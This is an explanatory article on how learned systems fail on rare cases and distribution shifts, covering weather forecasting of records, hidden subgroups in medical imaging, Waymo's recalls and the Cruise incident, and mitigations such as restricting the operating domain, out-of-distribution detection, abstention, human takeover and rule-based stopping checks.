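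Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, tested four learned ensembles at thresholds well beyond the local records. They beat the physics-based ensemble on heat and cold in almost every comparison, but results for wind were mixed. However, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement on two-day forecasts of record heat came from cases in which no record occurred. When a record did occur, its forecasts were about 3% worse than the physics-based ones. Only 28 heat cases exceeded the old record by more than two local standard deviations, and neighbouring cases may belong to the same heatwave. Some rankings also changed when the team checked the forecasts against ECMWF's own analysis instead of ERA5.

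Cyclone forecasts have improved unevenly. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) reports that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted storm locations better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms from 2025, but still underestimated peak winds.

These results are good evidence against the claim that learned models can't forecast records. They are compatible with the cyclone experiment because, as Van Velthoven and colleagues point out, a local record may resemble weather from elsewhere in a global model's training data. The FourCastNet version that failed was trained without strong tropical cyclones from any region.

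### Hidden subgroups in medicine

Medical datasets often give common and rare forms of a disease the same label, so a test may not reveal which form a model misses. In 2019, Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues called this problem hidden stratification. One of their models detected 98.1% of hip fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which made up 6% of the fractures. By these figures, subtle fractures accounted for almost a third of those it missed. Doctors are also most likely to need help with subtle fractures.

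A model for detecting collapsed lungs had a more dangerous weakness, because it did worse on patients whom doctors had not yet treated. Its AUC, the probability that it gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it, was 0.87 overall. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a chest drain, which is a treatment for a collapsed lung, and 0.77 for those without one. The model had probably learned to use the drain as a sign of a collapsed lung.

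Training on much larger collections of images has since helped with some rare diseases. In 2024, Eugene Vorontsov and colleagues trained a model called Virchow on about 1.5 million microscope slides of tissue. A cancer detector built on it had an AUC of 0.95 across 16 types of cancer and 0.937 on the seven rare types. The difference is small, probably because rare cancers share visible features with common ones. The detector did worse on bone cancer, one of the rare types, with an AUC of 0.84.

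Naming a rare disease is harder than detecting that something is wrong. Justin Reese and colleagues tested language models available in 2024 on more than 5,000 published cases of rare genetic disease. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, ranked the correct diagnosis first in 23.6% of cases. Exomiser, an older program that compares a patient's symptoms with a curated database, did so in 35.5%. In 2025, Weike Zhao and colleagues reported 57% for DeepRare, which combines a language model with searches of medical sources. The two studies used different cases, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but searching medical sources should help when a model's training text contains little about a disease.

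Patients can also be rare in a dataset because of who they are. Yuzhe Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a chest X-ray model called CheXzero on data from several countries. It missed disease more often in marginalised groups, and even more often in combined groups such as Black women. Combined groups are smaller, so hospitals have less data for testing a model on them. Suppose a model misses disease in 6% of sick patients overall, and a hospital tests it on 100 sick patients from one such group and it misses 10. The true miss rate for that group could be anywhere from about 5% to 18%, so the hospital couldn't tell whether the model was as good for the group as for patients overall.

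### What Waymo's recalls reveal

In the United States, manufacturers must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). For driverless cars, a recall usually means a software update. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* counted six Waymo recalls by June 2026, including these five.

| Date | What failed | Reported events | Vehicles |
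|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Predicting the path of a pickup truck towed at an angle | 2 collisions with the same truck | 444 |
| June 2024 | Avoiding a utility pole | 1 collision | 672 |
| May 2025 | Avoiding chains, gates and similar barriers | 16 collisions | 1,212 |
| December 2025 | Stopping for school buses | At least 19 violations in Austin | 3,067 |
| June 2026 | Staying out of motorway construction zones | 13 entries | 3,871 |

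NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives Waymo's account of the June recall. On April 11 and 19, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had improved how its cars identified and responded to closures. Then, on May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

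Waymo restricted motorway driving again on May 19 and began updating its cars' software on June 16. The new version recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help. Waymo's cars began returning to motorways on June 25, and every driverless car had the update by June 29.

The 13 events happened on three days, so they are far from 13 independent failures. When all cars run the same software, one confusing layout can make several fail in the same night. According to the filing, an estimated 100% of the 3,871 vehicles had the defect. The filing doesn't include motorway mileage, and Waymo's published crash comparison excludes motorways, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate.

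A correction may also cover too few variations of a problem. Waymo's first response to the Phoenix events did not prevent the failure with cones in California. The Austin school district reported further violations after Waymo updated how its software handles school buses. Testing a correction only on the recorded events would miss such variations.

### Restricting the operating domain

Operators can restrict a system's operating domain, the conditions in which it may run, to limit the harm from cases it can't handle. This reduces the number of combinations of conditions and the risk of a distribution shift. If engineers describe the conditions as yes-or-no variables, excluding one, such as snow, halves the number of possible combinations and removes the need for training data that includes it. Waymo did this in May 2026, when it kept its cars off motorways while engineers corrected the software.

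The restriction works only if the system or its operator can tell when a condition no longer holds. Operators can easily exclude motorways, because maps show them, but a construction zone can appear overnight on a permitted road. A hospital can restrict an X-ray program to adults, but can't exclude patients with an untreated collapsed lung, because finding them is the program's purpose. Narrow limits also make a system less useful, which gives its operator a reason to widen them.

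### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

To address the missing mass, another program can check each input and raise an alarm if it looks unlike the training data. One approach estimates the probability density of each input and flags those with a low value, but this can fail badly in high dimensions. For 10,000 independent numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the density is highest where every number is zero, but nearly all real samples lie about 100 units from that point. An input of all zeros would therefore have a higher density than any real sample and would not be flagged. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues found a similar failure in 2018, when models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to those photographs.

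Engineers can instead train several models and flag inputs on which they disagree. This method failed for Hurricane Lee, because five separately trained models all wrongly predicted that the storm would weaken. Zhang and colleagues also found that different learned weather models tend to make errors on the same record-breaking events, possibly because they share training data.

As with logit adjustment, false alarms can far outnumber the rare cases found. If a car checks one scene per second and its detector wrongly flags 1% of ordinary scenes, it raises a false alarm about every 100 seconds. Engineers can raise the alarm threshold, but the detector then misses more unfamiliar scenes. A rare combination of familiar conditions may not trigger an alarm at all.

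### Abstaining or stopping

A system that detects its own uncertainty can abstain, as when a diagnostic program leaves a difficult image to a doctor. This prevents some errors on cases with too little training data, but abstaining helps little if the program is confident about the wrong answer. Erik Jones and colleagues found in 2020 that abstaining on the least confident cases could raise average accuracy while widening the gaps between groups. In some tests, abstaining lowered accuracy on the worst-served group.

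Driving software can't simply abstain while the car is moving, so it needs a safe way to stop. Stopping safely also depends on interpreting the scene correctly. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car hit her and stopped. Its software then misidentified the collision and didn't recognise that she was under the car, so it pulled over to the side, dragging her about 6 metres. The manoeuvre was meant to reduce danger but injured her further. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they respond after a crash.

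### Human takeover

People can use general knowledge to handle cases that are missing from a system's training data, but only if they have enough time and information and are willing to disagree with the system. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and about 45%. Many of these doctors failed to correct wrong suggestions even though they could probably have assessed the images correctly on their own.

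Remote assistance can also fail when many cars need it at once. If each car in a fleet of 3,000 needs one minute of help every 10 hours, five people could handle the average workload. If a power cut makes every car need that help every 10 minutes, the company needs 300 people. Something similar happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a large power cut disabled traffic lights. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but some requested confirmation from remote staff. The requests caused delays, cars blocked junctions, and Waymo temporarily suspended its service.

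### Rule-based checks

An independent rule can override a learned system without needing examples of every rare case. For example, a controller can require that a car always be able to stop before the nearest obstacle. With speed v, reaction time t and braking deceleration b, the stopping distance is

v·t + v²/(2b).

A vehicle moving at 30 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, travels 15 metres before braking and 75 metres while braking, so it needs 90 metres to stop. A rule based on stopping distance applies equally to a car, a canoe or a piano in the road, so it avoids much of the problem of having little data on rare objects.

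The controller still depends on the obstacle being detected. If it relies on the same learned perception system as the rest of the car, it has the same blind spots. A separate radar reduces this risk, but its false detections could cause sudden braking. Rules can also be incomplete. A lane closed by cones may be physically empty, so a rule about stopping distance would let the car enter. A second rule could forbid entering closed lanes, but the car would still have to recognise the closure and choose what to do if staying out meant hitting something. Waymo's account of the May failures mentions both problems.

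### Gradual expansion

Operators can also start with a few vehicles or patients and expand slowly. This gives them a chance to find rare failures and distribution shifts while fewer people are exposed. They can estimate what remains to be found from how often they have seen each kind of failure so far. I. J. Good and George Toulmin showed in 1956 that doubling the amount of observation should reveal about

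F₁ − F₂ + F₃ − F₄ + …

new kinds, where F₁ is the number of kinds seen once, F₂ the number seen twice, and so on. Suppose a company's log contains 12 kinds of failure seen once, five seen twice, two seen three times and one seen four times. Driving the same distance again should reveal about 12 − 5 + 2 − 1, or eight, new kinds. The company could wait until this estimate is low before it expands further.

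The estimate is less reliable for expansions much larger than a doubling. It also counts kinds of failure without measuring the harm each causes, and it doesn't cover a distribution shift, such as a move from city streets to motorways. Waymo opened motorway rides to the public in November 2025, after testing with employees, but the construction-zone failures in its recall report began only in April 2026.
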